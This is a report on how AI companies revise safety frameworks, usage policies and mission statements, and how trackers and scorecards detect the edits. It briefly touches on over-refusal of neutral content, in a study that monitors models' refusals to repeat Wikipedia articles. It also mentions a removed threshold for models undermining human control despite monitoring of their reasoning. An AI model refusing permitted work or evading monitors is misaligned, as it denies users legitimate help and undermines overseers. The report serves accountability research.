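Google DeepMind explained one change in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* particularly well. Version 1.0 described four levels of protection against misuse, numbered 0 to 3. At level 2, the company would release a model only after showing that its safeguards met a target. It had not yet decided which dangerous abilities called for which level. Version 2.0 replaced the levels with one process for every misuse threshold. Staff write a safety case, a governance body has to approve it before general release, and staff update it afterwards.

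Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, justifies the change on the grounds that "all critical capabilities warrant this thorough mitigation process". Level 3 had been for abilities that nobody should be able to access at all, and the company argued in a footnote to the framework that the new process "extends naturally" to those. Google DeepMind published enough that a critic could respond that a safety case only has to show that a risk is acceptable, which is a lower standard than preventing access.

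Google DeepMind explained another change only in a footnote. Version 1.0 had an "Autonomy" category for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves, and version 2.0 removed it. According to the footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the new section on misalignment covers most of the risk, and the remaining misuse risk needs no special limits on deployment. The announcement doesn't mention the removal, although the company did log the repair of a broken link to Google's AI Principles in March 2025.

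### When Google DeepMind tests its models

Google DeepMind has changed its testing rule in every revision, and has never fully explained why.

| Version | When it tests | What it told readers about the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Aims for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | "Regularly", and when a model might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones | Nothing |
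| 3.0 | At a new model's first external release, then whenever an update is materially more capable | "More detail" about risk assessment |
| 3.1 | As before, but an update must also threaten the case for accepting the model's risks | "More detail" about risk management |

The testing intervals in version 1.0 determined how sensitive the tests had to be. A model was supposed to trip an early warning test at least one interval before reaching a dangerous threshold, so that it could not cross the threshold between two rounds of testing. Version 2.0 kept the idea of a warning before the next round, but without a stated interval, outsiders cannot tell how large the margin is or whether a test is overdue. The intervals had been a goal rather than a firm promise, since Google DeepMind had said only that it was "aiming" for them. OpenAI dropped a similar schedule two months later and also left the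 removal off its list of changes.

Version 3.0 again gave outsiders something to check. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson replied that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests.

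Two months later, Google DeepMind added the second condition. In version 3.0, it had explained that it reassesses improved models *because* an improvement may undermine the case for accepting their risks. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it reassesses them only *if* it believes the improvement could undermine that case. The company could therefore accept that a score had more than doubled and still decide not to reassess the model.

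Google DeepMind could reasonably argue that version 3.0 already let it skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate", and that the new condition only makes this explicit. The changelog does not give that explanation. The company does not seem to have said whether the dispute over Deep Think influenced the new wording, and the timing alone does not show that it did.

### What disappeared in version 3.0

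In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind said that if a model set off the warning tests before suitable protections were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous while unprotected. In version 2.0, it said its response "may involve" a hold. Version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) omits the sentence. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called version 3.0 "our most comprehensive approach yet" and did not mention the deletion.

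Its practical effect is uncertain. Google DeepMind still has to approve a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a threshold, and version 3.0 sets security conditions for "further development" of such a model. This may be why METR, which used version 3.0 for its comparison, still counted Google DeepMind among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. But the company can also meet those conditions by judging its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models.

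Flynn and colleagues also wrote that the company had "sharpened" its thresholds to pick out the most critical threats. In version 2.0, a model reached the first threshold for AI research if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as the example. Version 3.0 keeps only "has been used" and drops the example, which contained the definition's only number, so "sharpened" is an odd description of the change. A model that could double the pace of research no longer reaches the threshold until someone has used it to speed up progress. The company may have found real acceleration easier to measure than potential acceleration, and it still has alert thresholds that are meant to give earlier warning.

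In versions 1.0 and 2.0, Google DeepMind also promised to "publish substantive revisions as appropriate". The new section on updates in version 3.0 covers yearly updates and internal review but not publication. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 anyway, so the omission has had no visible effect.

### The changelog in version 3.1

Google DeepMind announced version 3.1 by adding two sentences under a new heading in the September 2025 post and marking the post as updated, rather than writing a new announcement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, points out that version 3.1 was the only version without a press release.

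The framework itself contained the company's first proper list of changes. The six entries include a new tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe, and stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The GovAI reviewer welcomed both changes and the clearer account of when Google reassesses its models. The reviewer did not comment on the second condition for reassessment, so even a specialist may have missed it or thought it too minor to mention.

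At least two other changes are missing from the list. Google DeepMind used to promise to *update* the framework at least once a year, and now promises to *review* it, which it can do without changing anything. It also removed a threshold called Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, for models that could undermine human control even while someone monitors their written reasoning. The changelog says that the misalignment section was merged with another one, but doesn't mention that the merger removed this threshold. The company had described the threshold as illustrative and had no safeguard to attach to it, so the removal changed little in practice, but the threshold did mark the point at which the company's main proposed safeguard would stop working.

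### Meta's new name and missing words

In its first framework, Meta (2025) wrote that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk, "we will stop development and implement the measures outlined in Table 1". The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has almost the same sentence but omits the words "stop development and". In the table, the label "Stop development" became "Develop with Mitigations", and for the next level down, "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations".

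Meta weakened its commitments less than the labels suggest. The 2025 text already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. For critical models, the new text allows development to continue only if Meta has completed its risk assessments and shown that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. If no safeguards can do that, Meta must still stop development. However, the table requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", so it is unclear which standard applies. Meta also replaced its rule that only "a small number of experts" could access critical models with a requirement for "heightened access controls".

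In other respects the new framework is stricter. It adds loss of control to the risks Meta tests for. A model once had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to count as critical, and now it can also qualify if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to one. Meta therefore had a fair case for calling the revision "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). In that post, Meta describes the new name, the wider range of risks and a new series of safety reports, and explains that more advanced models need a more advanced approach, but it does not say what happened to the promise to stop development. A redline would have shown three deleted words in an otherwise familiar sentence, and Meta could have explained why it thought the new rule was equivalent.

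Meta does not appear to keep a public version history. It describes the new framework as having five sections, none of them about changes, though the introduction gives the old name. AGORA has an unofficial copy of the 2025 text labelled version 1.1, but Meta calls that text "the first iteration" within it. There is no obvious record of a version 1.0 or how it differed. On 27 August 2026, ConductAtlas logged small edits to the navigation and news links of a Meta page that still uses the framework's old name. The page seems to be a news post, so it does not show whether Meta still hosts the old framework.

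### xAI's path from the draft

In the draft dated 10 February, xAI (2025) promised an updated version "within three months". A second copy, dated 20 February, opens with the same words, and xAI (2025) also calls it the "first draft iteration". Its opening does not explain why there are two copies. Gallagher writes that the draft consisted largely of placeholders.

The fuller Risk Management Framework came out on 20 August, six months after the second copy and three months later than promised. The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not cover any version of xAI's chatbot Grok that people could use at the time. When xAI (2025) introduced the August version, it dropped that limit and referred to "AI models such as Grok". This seems to extend the framework considerably, but xAI does not appear to have drawn attention to it.

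The August version also said that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9% a week later and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Even if that exception was sensible, it changed what the rule meant, and xAI should have stated it in the framework before the release.

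xAI has revised the framework at least twice since then. In December, xAI (2025) renamed it and stated that it complies with California's law on frontier AI. In the June version, xAI (2026) uses terms from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. New legal duties are a likely reason for both revisions, but there is no sign that xAI has given this or any other reason, or listed what it changed.

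xAI gives each version its own dated file, which is better than overwriting the old text. A search index stored the 20 February draft from xAI's site in October 2025, so the draft was apparently still public two months after it was replaced. It is unclear whether the draft is still there in December 2026. Without a public list of versions, readers would need each old file's address to find it.

### The three records compared

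| Developer | Old text kept | Changes listed | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes, with links to every version | Six entries for version 3.1; selected changes before that | For some changes, in announcements and footnotes |
| Meta | Unofficial copy at AGORA; no official version history found | Main additions only, in the announcement | General reasons, but none for dropping "stop development" |
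| xAI | Separate dated files, but no list found; draft online until at least October 2025 | None found | None found |

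## Edits to policy pages and filings that outsiders noticed first

AI developers also make safety promises outside their safety frameworks, in rules for customers, statements of principle and descriptions of their mission. These texts usually lack a version history. A company can edit a web page in place, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitments to the White House, and the old text is then lost unless someone has kept a copy.

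Changes to policy pages and filings can also affect the frameworks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework partly because it already prohibited the use of its products for political manipulation. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework links to Google's AI Principles. If a company drops a rule from one of these documents, people who read only the framework's changelog won't find out.

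The table shows three edits that outsiders brought to public attention.

| Text | Before | After | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's usage policies | No activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare" | No using the service "to harm yourself or others", for example to "develop or use weapons" | 10 January 2024 |
| Google's AI Principles | A list of applications Google "will not pursue", including weapons and some surveillance | A section on "responsible development and deployment" | 4 February 2025 |
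| OpenAI's mission in its tax filings | To build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | "To ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Form signed 17 November 2025 |

### OpenAI's ban on military use

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the first of these edits two days after OpenAI made it. The news site had already reported the year before that OpenAI wouldn't say whether it would enforce the ban as the Pentagon's interest grew. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, hardly anyone else had noticed the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* soon reproduced screenshots of both versions, so readers could check the change.

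OpenAI disclosed the page's revision in a dated changelog entry. It wrote that the update was "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. But the entry doesn't mention the military or suggest that a prohibition was deleted.

When The Intercept asked about the deletion, OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said the company had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. He wrote that the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions".

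One test of the explanation about clarity is whether an army logistics officer would know if she could use ChatGPT to process procurement orders. She would have had good reason to think OpenAI's old policy prohibited this, but she couldn't tell whether the new one does. Filling in an order form harms nobody directly, but the order might be for artillery shells, and OpenAI's spokesperson wouldn't say which uses were prohibited. The new rule is easier to remember but less clear on this question.

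OpenAI's old rule on military use had problems too. It listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, so a military officer might have wondered whether harmless paperwork counted. Read broadly, the ban also excluded defensive work on computer networks, work that many people would welcome. OpenAI could have solved both problems by saying which military uses it allowed, but it removed the only words that addressed military use directly.

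Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military policies. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she recalls the old rule as "a complete prohibition on military use" when she joined in 2021, and calls the 2024 language "light on specifics, to put it mildly". She argues that companies leave these policies vague so that their leaders can keep their options open.

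Felix's second explanation is also hard to reconcile with the changelog. If OpenAI had only stated the same rule more clearly, it would not have gained a new "ability" to discuss military work. At least part of the purpose was to permit something the old text appeared to forbid. OpenAI told Engadget that it was already working with DARPA. If that work began before 10 January, the ban no longer matched what the company did. That would have been a respectable reason to change it, and OpenAI could have given that reason in one sentence of the changelog.

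Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told The Intercept that the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" might leave OpenAI room to support military operations if its product wasn't directly involved in developing weapons. In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* rules out using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. These limits are much more specific than the 2024 policy, but they also show how far OpenAI had moved from a general ban on military use.

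OpenAI has not restored the old wording. By October 2025, it prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", according to a saved copy of its *Usage policies* (2025). No changelog entry up to then mentions this rule, so readers can't tell from it when OpenAI introduced the rule. As with the stricter cybersecurity threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI left out a change that would have made it look good.

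OpenAI's disclosure has since improved. In July it published principles for its government and national security work, and it built them into the usage policies that took effect on 20 November (*Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, 2026). The changelog entry in *Usage policies* (2026) is dated 21 October, a month before the change took effect, and names the new approval requirements for national security and law enforcement. The page also links to the previous version. Weapons development and use remain prohibited, although OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to some of its rules. The changelog still describes the January 2024 update only as "clearer".

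### Google's list of applications it would not pursue

Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that it then decided not to renew. The principles listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue: weapons, certain surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate principles of international law. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that the list was still on the AI Principles page on 30 January 2025. Google removed it on 4 February.

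Bloomberg was the first to notice that Google had removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website*. Bloomberg's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) relied on screenshots of the old page to establish what had been removed. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google had replaced its list of ruled-out applications with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". A customer could have checked a proposed contract against the old list, but the new passage only describes how Google will make a decision and doesn't rule out any particular application.

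Google published a blog post the same day with a section headed "Updating AI Principles". In a passage quoted in Bicheno's *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others* (2025), the company said AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. It also argued that democracies should lead in developing the technology. But the post did not mention the promises Google was withdrawing, as the news agency AFP pointed out in Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025). When Bloomberg and AFP asked about the change, Google's spokespeople referred them to this post.

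*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the privacy group EPIC, criticized the change but said that Google had "announced an overhaul". Readers of Google's post could learn that the principles had changed, and roughly when. But the post did not mention that Google had dropped a promise about weapons, so readers would notice this only if they remembered the old page or found a copy. The omission seems unlikely to have been an oversight, because Google had written the original principles in response to protests about military work.

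The post does not explain the whole deletion either. Someone who thinks democracies should lead in AI might well conclude that a company shouldn't refuse to work on their weapons, but the argument is weaker for surveillance. Google had only ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025), so it could already help with surveillance that respected them. The same goes for the promise about international law. Google may not intend to break these norms, and may have thought its new language on oversight was enough to prevent it, but it did not make that case to readers who knew the old promises.

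Google was more open about its safety framework. It released version 2.0 the same day, with links to the earlier text, and the following month it noted in the framework that it had fixed a broken link to the AI Principles. The framework did not mention that the AI Principles page had lost its best-known section, a list that Google does not appear to have restored since.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

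OpenAI's non-profit parent must file a Form 990 with the US tax authority each year that includes a brief description of its mission. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission* (2026) explains that the authority makes these forms public. The mission statement has some legal weight because the authority can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

Alnoor Ebrahim, who wrote the article in The Week, is a professor at Tufts University who studies how non-profits are held to account. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders?*, he writes that he noticed the missing word while reviewing OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. The 2023 form described the company's mission in two sentences that used both "safely" and "safe", while the 2024 form used one sentence and neither word.

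*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) extended the comparison to every year. Simon Willison, who writes a blog about software and AI, copied the statements from nine filings on *Openai Inc*, a page in ProPublica's public archive of non-profits' tax filings. He gave each statement an artificial date and loaded them as successive versions of one document into Git, a program that software developers use to track edits. Git then showed what had been added and removed in each change.

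| Filing for | What changed in the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: help the world build "safe AI technology" and "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans openly |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
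| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence that does not mention safety |

Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but it appeared only in those for 2022 and 2023. The filings also contain six wordings, so the statement changed five times, not six. The article's main point still holds, because every earlier statement mentioned "safe" AI in some form and the new one does not.

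OpenAI does not seem to have replied directly to Ebrahim's finding. Gioino quotes the company as having "addressed the changes", but the quotation comes from a post that OpenAI (2024) published almost eleven months before its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the form. In that post, OpenAI described how it had rephrased its mission in 2019, when it created a for-profit arm. It wrote that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal" of benefiting humanity.

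The post is still useful evidence because it shows that the short wording was about six years old when it appeared in the tax form. OpenAI's articles of incorporation contained it too. Critics of the company's restructuring quoted that wording in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) as the charitable purpose they wanted to protect. OpenAI may therefore have been making its tax form match its other documents. The form's list of the year's achievements still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity", a phrase OpenAI would probably have caught if it had been determined to remove the idea of safety.

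However, this explanation leaves some questions open. OpenAI kept the longer statement in its filings for years after 2019 and added "safely" to it in 2022, so it was apparently content to use both. In 2019 it also paired the short mission with a plan to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The 2024 form gives the mission without such a plan.

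Ebrahim takes the new wording as a sign that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety. The missing "safely" is weak evidence for this, given how old the short version is. The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" fits his argument better, because it coincided with a restructuring that let investors own shares without a cap on their profits. He also argues that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it, a concern that applies whatever the reason for the change.

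OpenAI can't quietly overwrite last year's tax filing as it can a web page, and the public has a complete version history because the law requires one. But the forms arrive late. The statement for 2024 was not public until November 2025, and Ebrahim's article appeared about three months after that. OpenAI also doesn't have to say in the mission section whether the wording is new or why it changed.

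There is no sign that OpenAI has restored "safely" to its mission statement. In the national security principles it published in July 2026, OpenAI described its mission as ensuring "that AGI benefits all of humanity".

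## How outside trackers detect changes

Bloomberg could show what Google had deleted from its AI Principles because it had screenshots of the old page. Trackers (outside people, groups and services that monitor policy texts) routinely save such copies before anyone knows which will matter. Automated trackers save dated copies of chosen pages, extract the policy text, check it for changes, mark any differences and rate how much they matter. Ideally, a person then reads the result.

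### From web page to alert

Someone first has to decide which web addresses to watch. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts*, a guide to a free system for tracking companies' terms, explains that contributors write a short file giving the page's address and identifying the part that holds the terms. The software checks only what the file specifies. xAI publishes each version of its framework as a separate dated file, so a tracker watching only the August 2025 file would have recorded no change when xAI replaced the framework that December. Companies also move pages, and the old address may then lead to an error message or a different text, which software can wrongly record as a rewrite.

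Next, the software visits each address on a schedule and saves a snapshot, a dated copy of what it finds. If a company makes an edit and undoes it between two visits, the tracker misses both changes. Many modern pages are almost empty until a script fills them in, so a simple download saves very little. ConductAtlas uses a headless browser, which runs the scripts without displaying the page on a screen, according to its *How the archive is captured and verified*. Some websites block automated visitors, and a saved "access denied" page can look like a deleted policy.

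Companies often publish their safety frameworks as PDFs, and they can replace the file behind a link without changing the page that links to it. A tracker that saves only the page will miss the change, so trackers have to download the PDF as well.

The snapshot contains more than the policy. Open Terms Archive's software first selects the section with the terms, leaving out menus, footers and cookie banners. It then removes leftovers such as advertisements and internal links, and filters out details that change constantly, such as "updated three days ago". A new menu item sets off an alert if these rules are too loose, and part of the policy gets cut if they are too strict. A redesign of the website can also break the rules. Open Terms Archive keeps the raw snapshots so that a contributor who finds a mistake can correct the rule and extract the text again.

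The software detects changes by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints of the text. ConductAtlas uses a standard method, SHA-256, that turns a document of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one, so comparing hashes quickly shows whether a document has changed but not by how much. A hash of a whole web page also covers code that readers never see. The Narrative Map's *How it works*, which describes a tool for following edits to news articles, explains that a page's hash can change because of its advertising or analytics code while the article stays identical.

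When a tracker publishes a hash, anyone can also check that the saved copy hasn't been altered since. The hash doesn't establish that the copy was accurate in the first place, so ConductAtlas refers to a separate copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine where there is one.

If the hash has changed, the software runs a diff. ConductAtlas, for example, compares the two texts sentence by sentence. Software may extract the same paragraph from a PDF with different line breaks and report a change that isn't there. ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* lists PDF extraction, redesigns and blocked visits as causes of false changes. The tracker checks 112 Australian government statements on the use of AI every day and had logged 436 changes by June 2026. Its maintainer flags false changes by hand, and the site hides them by default.

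The tracker still has to decide whether a real change matters. ConductAtlas uses Anthropic's Claude models to help rate severity as high, medium or low, and acknowledges that this produces errors. It does not say whether a person checks each alert before publication. It judges severity by the effect on users, such as which rights they give up and whether they can opt out. These criteria work well for a phone company's contract but badly for a safety framework. A developer that drops a promise to pause training takes no legal right away from its customers, so the change could easily get a low rating.

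### Two alerts about one OpenAI page

ConductAtlas monitors OpenAI's web page for its Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to address its legal obligations. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change on 21 July, when the start of the page's hash changed from f7069bac to 038297ec. It recorded another change on 11 August. Both times, the only difference was in a "Keep reading" list of links to other OpenAI articles.

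| Place in the list | 18 July | 21 July | 11 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Why teens deserve access to safe AI | Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models | Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows |
| Second | GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness | Why teens deserve access to safe AI | Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models |
| Third | OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty | GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness | Why teens deserve access to safe AI |

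A person can see at a glance that OpenAI's website added a newer article at the top and dropped the oldest. The software detected the changes correctly, but the accompanying summaries were unreliable.

The July summary correctly called the change editorial, but it wrongly reported that the new link had replaced the one about teenagers. The teenagers link had only moved down a place, and the bug bounty link had disappeared.

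The August summary was more misleading. It said that the framework "now leads with this cybersecurity-focused governance piece", but the list is in the last of the eight sentences on the captured page and isn't part of the framework. OpenAI had announced four days earlier that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. A subscriber could easily have believed the company had rewritten its framework in response.

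ConductAtlas correctly rated both changes as low severity. It says it checks whether a change is substantive before recording a new version, but this check failed twice on the same list. Open Terms Archive's rule for removing internal links would probably have prevented both alerts. ConductAtlas keeps a public log of corrections and promises to annotate faulty records where appropriate, but neither of these records has a note.

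Missing a real change would be worse than raising a false alarm. An eight-sentence page can't contain the whole framework, so if OpenAI rewrote the framework without also editing the page, this comparison would miss the change. ConductAtlas would have to track the full document separately.

On 19 August, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI's main safety page had a new layout and three more sentences. The count rose only because the notice "Your browser does not support the video tag" now appeared three times. But in a list of featured articles, OpenAI had also replaced its April 2025 post on the Preparedness Framework with one from the previous day, in which the company said the framework would evolve. Someone trying to work out which rules OpenAI currently follows would want to know this. ConductAtlas mentioned the swap in its summary but again gave the change a low rating, and by default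 its *Recent policy changes* shows only changes rated medium or high.

### Who watches which texts

Most automated trackers focus on customer terms. AI safety groups cover the frameworks more closely, and some also judge whether companies keep their commitments. The table compares the main trackers, with some figures taken from ConductAtlas' *Watch how AI platforms rewrite the rules on your data*, Open Terms Archive and The Midas Project's *Holding The Hyperscalers Accountable*.

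| Tracker | Run and funded by | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ConductAtlas | An independent service funded by subscriptions; the archive is free to read | 59 AI platforms, with 17 documents from OpenAI and 8 from Anthropic; Google DeepMind is "monitoring pending" |
| Generative AI Contrib | Volunteers; Open Terms Archive hosts and sponsors it | 141 documents from 48 services, every 12 hours since September 2023 |
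| GenAI Governance Archive | A research centre at the University of Bremen, using Open Terms Archive's software | 56 documents from 11 services, every 12 hours since November 2025 |
| Wayback Machine | The Internet Archive, a non-profit library | Web pages of all kinds since the late 1990s |
| Watchtower | The Midas Project, a non-profit that relies on donations | Changes to, and violations of, AI companies' safety policies |
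| List of frontier safety policies | METR, a non-profit | Published frameworks, and companies that promised one and have none |

The Wayback Machine is the usual fallback when nobody was tracking a page, but it saves some pages much more often than others. According to The Narrative Map, it may save a major news story several times an hour and a quieter page once a month. If the copies from 1 March and 1 April differ, a reader knows only that the page changed between those dates. Anyone who expects an edit can shorten that period by asking the Wayback Machine to save the page beforehand.

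Newer trackers have no records of their own from before they started. Ben Swift began the Australian archive in November 2025, but agencies had been required to publish their statements since that February, so the first nine months are missing. Open Terms Archive can import older copies from other collections, including the Internet Archive, but only if someone saved them.

Trackers also differ in purpose. ConductAtlas describes itself as neutral and unaffiliated with the companies it tracks, and says it only reports what their documents state. But it relies on Anthropic's models to rate changes at Anthropic and its competitors. This could skew the ratings, though there is no sign that it has.

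The Midas Project is openly an advocacy group, and it says it publicly presses companies to correct course when it finds them backtracking. Its tracker, Watchtower, covers changes to safety frameworks more directly than any other tracker. It has also covered other promises, such as the White House commitments that Anthropic removed from its website. The group's staff also examine whether companies do what their documents say, which can't be determined by comparing versions of the text.

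Automated trackers detect edits, so they would have missed the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Gallagher, writing for The Midas Project, reports that this was the first model OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. The group read the Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who had both criticised OpenAI's 2025 changelog, thought the wording was clear. Nobody had edited the framework, but if OpenAI's reading prevails, the rule is narrower in practice than many readers believed.

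METR's list is much more restrained. METR states that indexing a document doesn't mean endorsing it, and hopes that easier access will lead to more comparison and criticism. It still has to judge what counts as a framework. In late 2025 it noted that IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance practices, and that Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. METR also offers to help companies that are exploring safety policies, so it is closer to the industry than The Midas Project. That closeness is less of a concern for a list of documents than it would be for a set of grades.

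### A diff made by a reader

Readers can also compare versions themselves. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, in the autumn of 2026. For *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) commissioned a diff in a shared Google Doc and worked from it. He had already written at length about an earlier version, so he could skip the many passages that OpenAI had only moved or reworded and focus on what looked new and important.

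He concluded that the new version was similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and that the strictest limits were unchanged. He liked a new section on supporting human oversight, correction and shutdown. OpenAI also added a rule that the model must not get round a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. It would have been hard to tell from an automated alert that the two versions were similar overall, because OpenAI had edited so many lines.

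His comparison also let him check OpenAI's own account of the changes. OpenAI disclosed in its changelog that it had moved a principle about controlling side effects from "root" level, which users can't override, to "user" level, which they can. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this but reported an assessment from Claude Opus, an AI model, that it made no practical difference. He objected more to how OpenAI described another change. It had largely removed sections telling the model to "love humanity" and "be curious", and described this as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz argued that loving humanity is not a matter of style. A reader who had only the changelog, and not the old text, would not have known that OpenAI's description was open to dispute.

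The method depends heavily on one person's knowledge and interests. Mowshowitz looked for what seemed important to him, so he could have missed an edit that another specialist would have noticed. Publishing the diff reduces this problem because other readers can check the same document.

### Scorecards

Unlike text trackers, which record changes to a company's wording, scorecards grade the company, usually on many things at once. The Midas Project, which runs Watchtower, also runs a scorecard called the Seoul Tracker. It assesses, on five components, whether the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024 kept their promises. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet every component.

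Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch scored companies on a much wider range of safety practices. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he announced a rebuilt version but wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why, in that case, it displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, though he said he might return to it or hand it over. He had run it alone, which shows how fragile this kind of monitoring can be. His notice at the top of the page was useful because an outdated tracker can mislead readers who don't know it is no longer maintained.

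The best-known current scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute published only the average of their grades, so readers can't tell where the experts disagreed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

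The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and they described this as a "moving goalpost". But the grades are a poor guide to such changes. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the same edition, two months after it published a framework without the words "stop development". It may have deserved to rise for other reasons, such as the wider range of risks it now tests for.

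The cut-off date also limits the index. It came out in July but could not cover the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect that month or the rewrite OpenAI announced in August. The next edition may consider both, but readers who need the current text of a framework have to use another source.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several prominent people who share that concern. The evidence also depends partly on companies' cooperation, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which received a failing grade, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights and let customers add their own controls. These are reasonable objections to a grade, which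 reflects the reviewers' priorities, but they would matter little for a diff of two framework versions, which anyone can check against the texts. The institute invites corrections by email.

Other scorecards focus more on the wording of the frameworks. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded the text of twelve frameworks in late 2025. Repeated assessments of this kind could show whether frameworks were getting stronger or weaker, but only if the graders applied the same criteria each time.

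### Testing the models instead of reading the policies

A company can also change how its models behave without editing any policy. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system to detect such changes. They prompted models with "repeat after me:" followed by the text of each of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on 421 social and political topics. The articles are factual and neutral in tone, so the researchers expected few refusals. They used the same version of each article throughout, so a new refusal could not be due to a change in the text.

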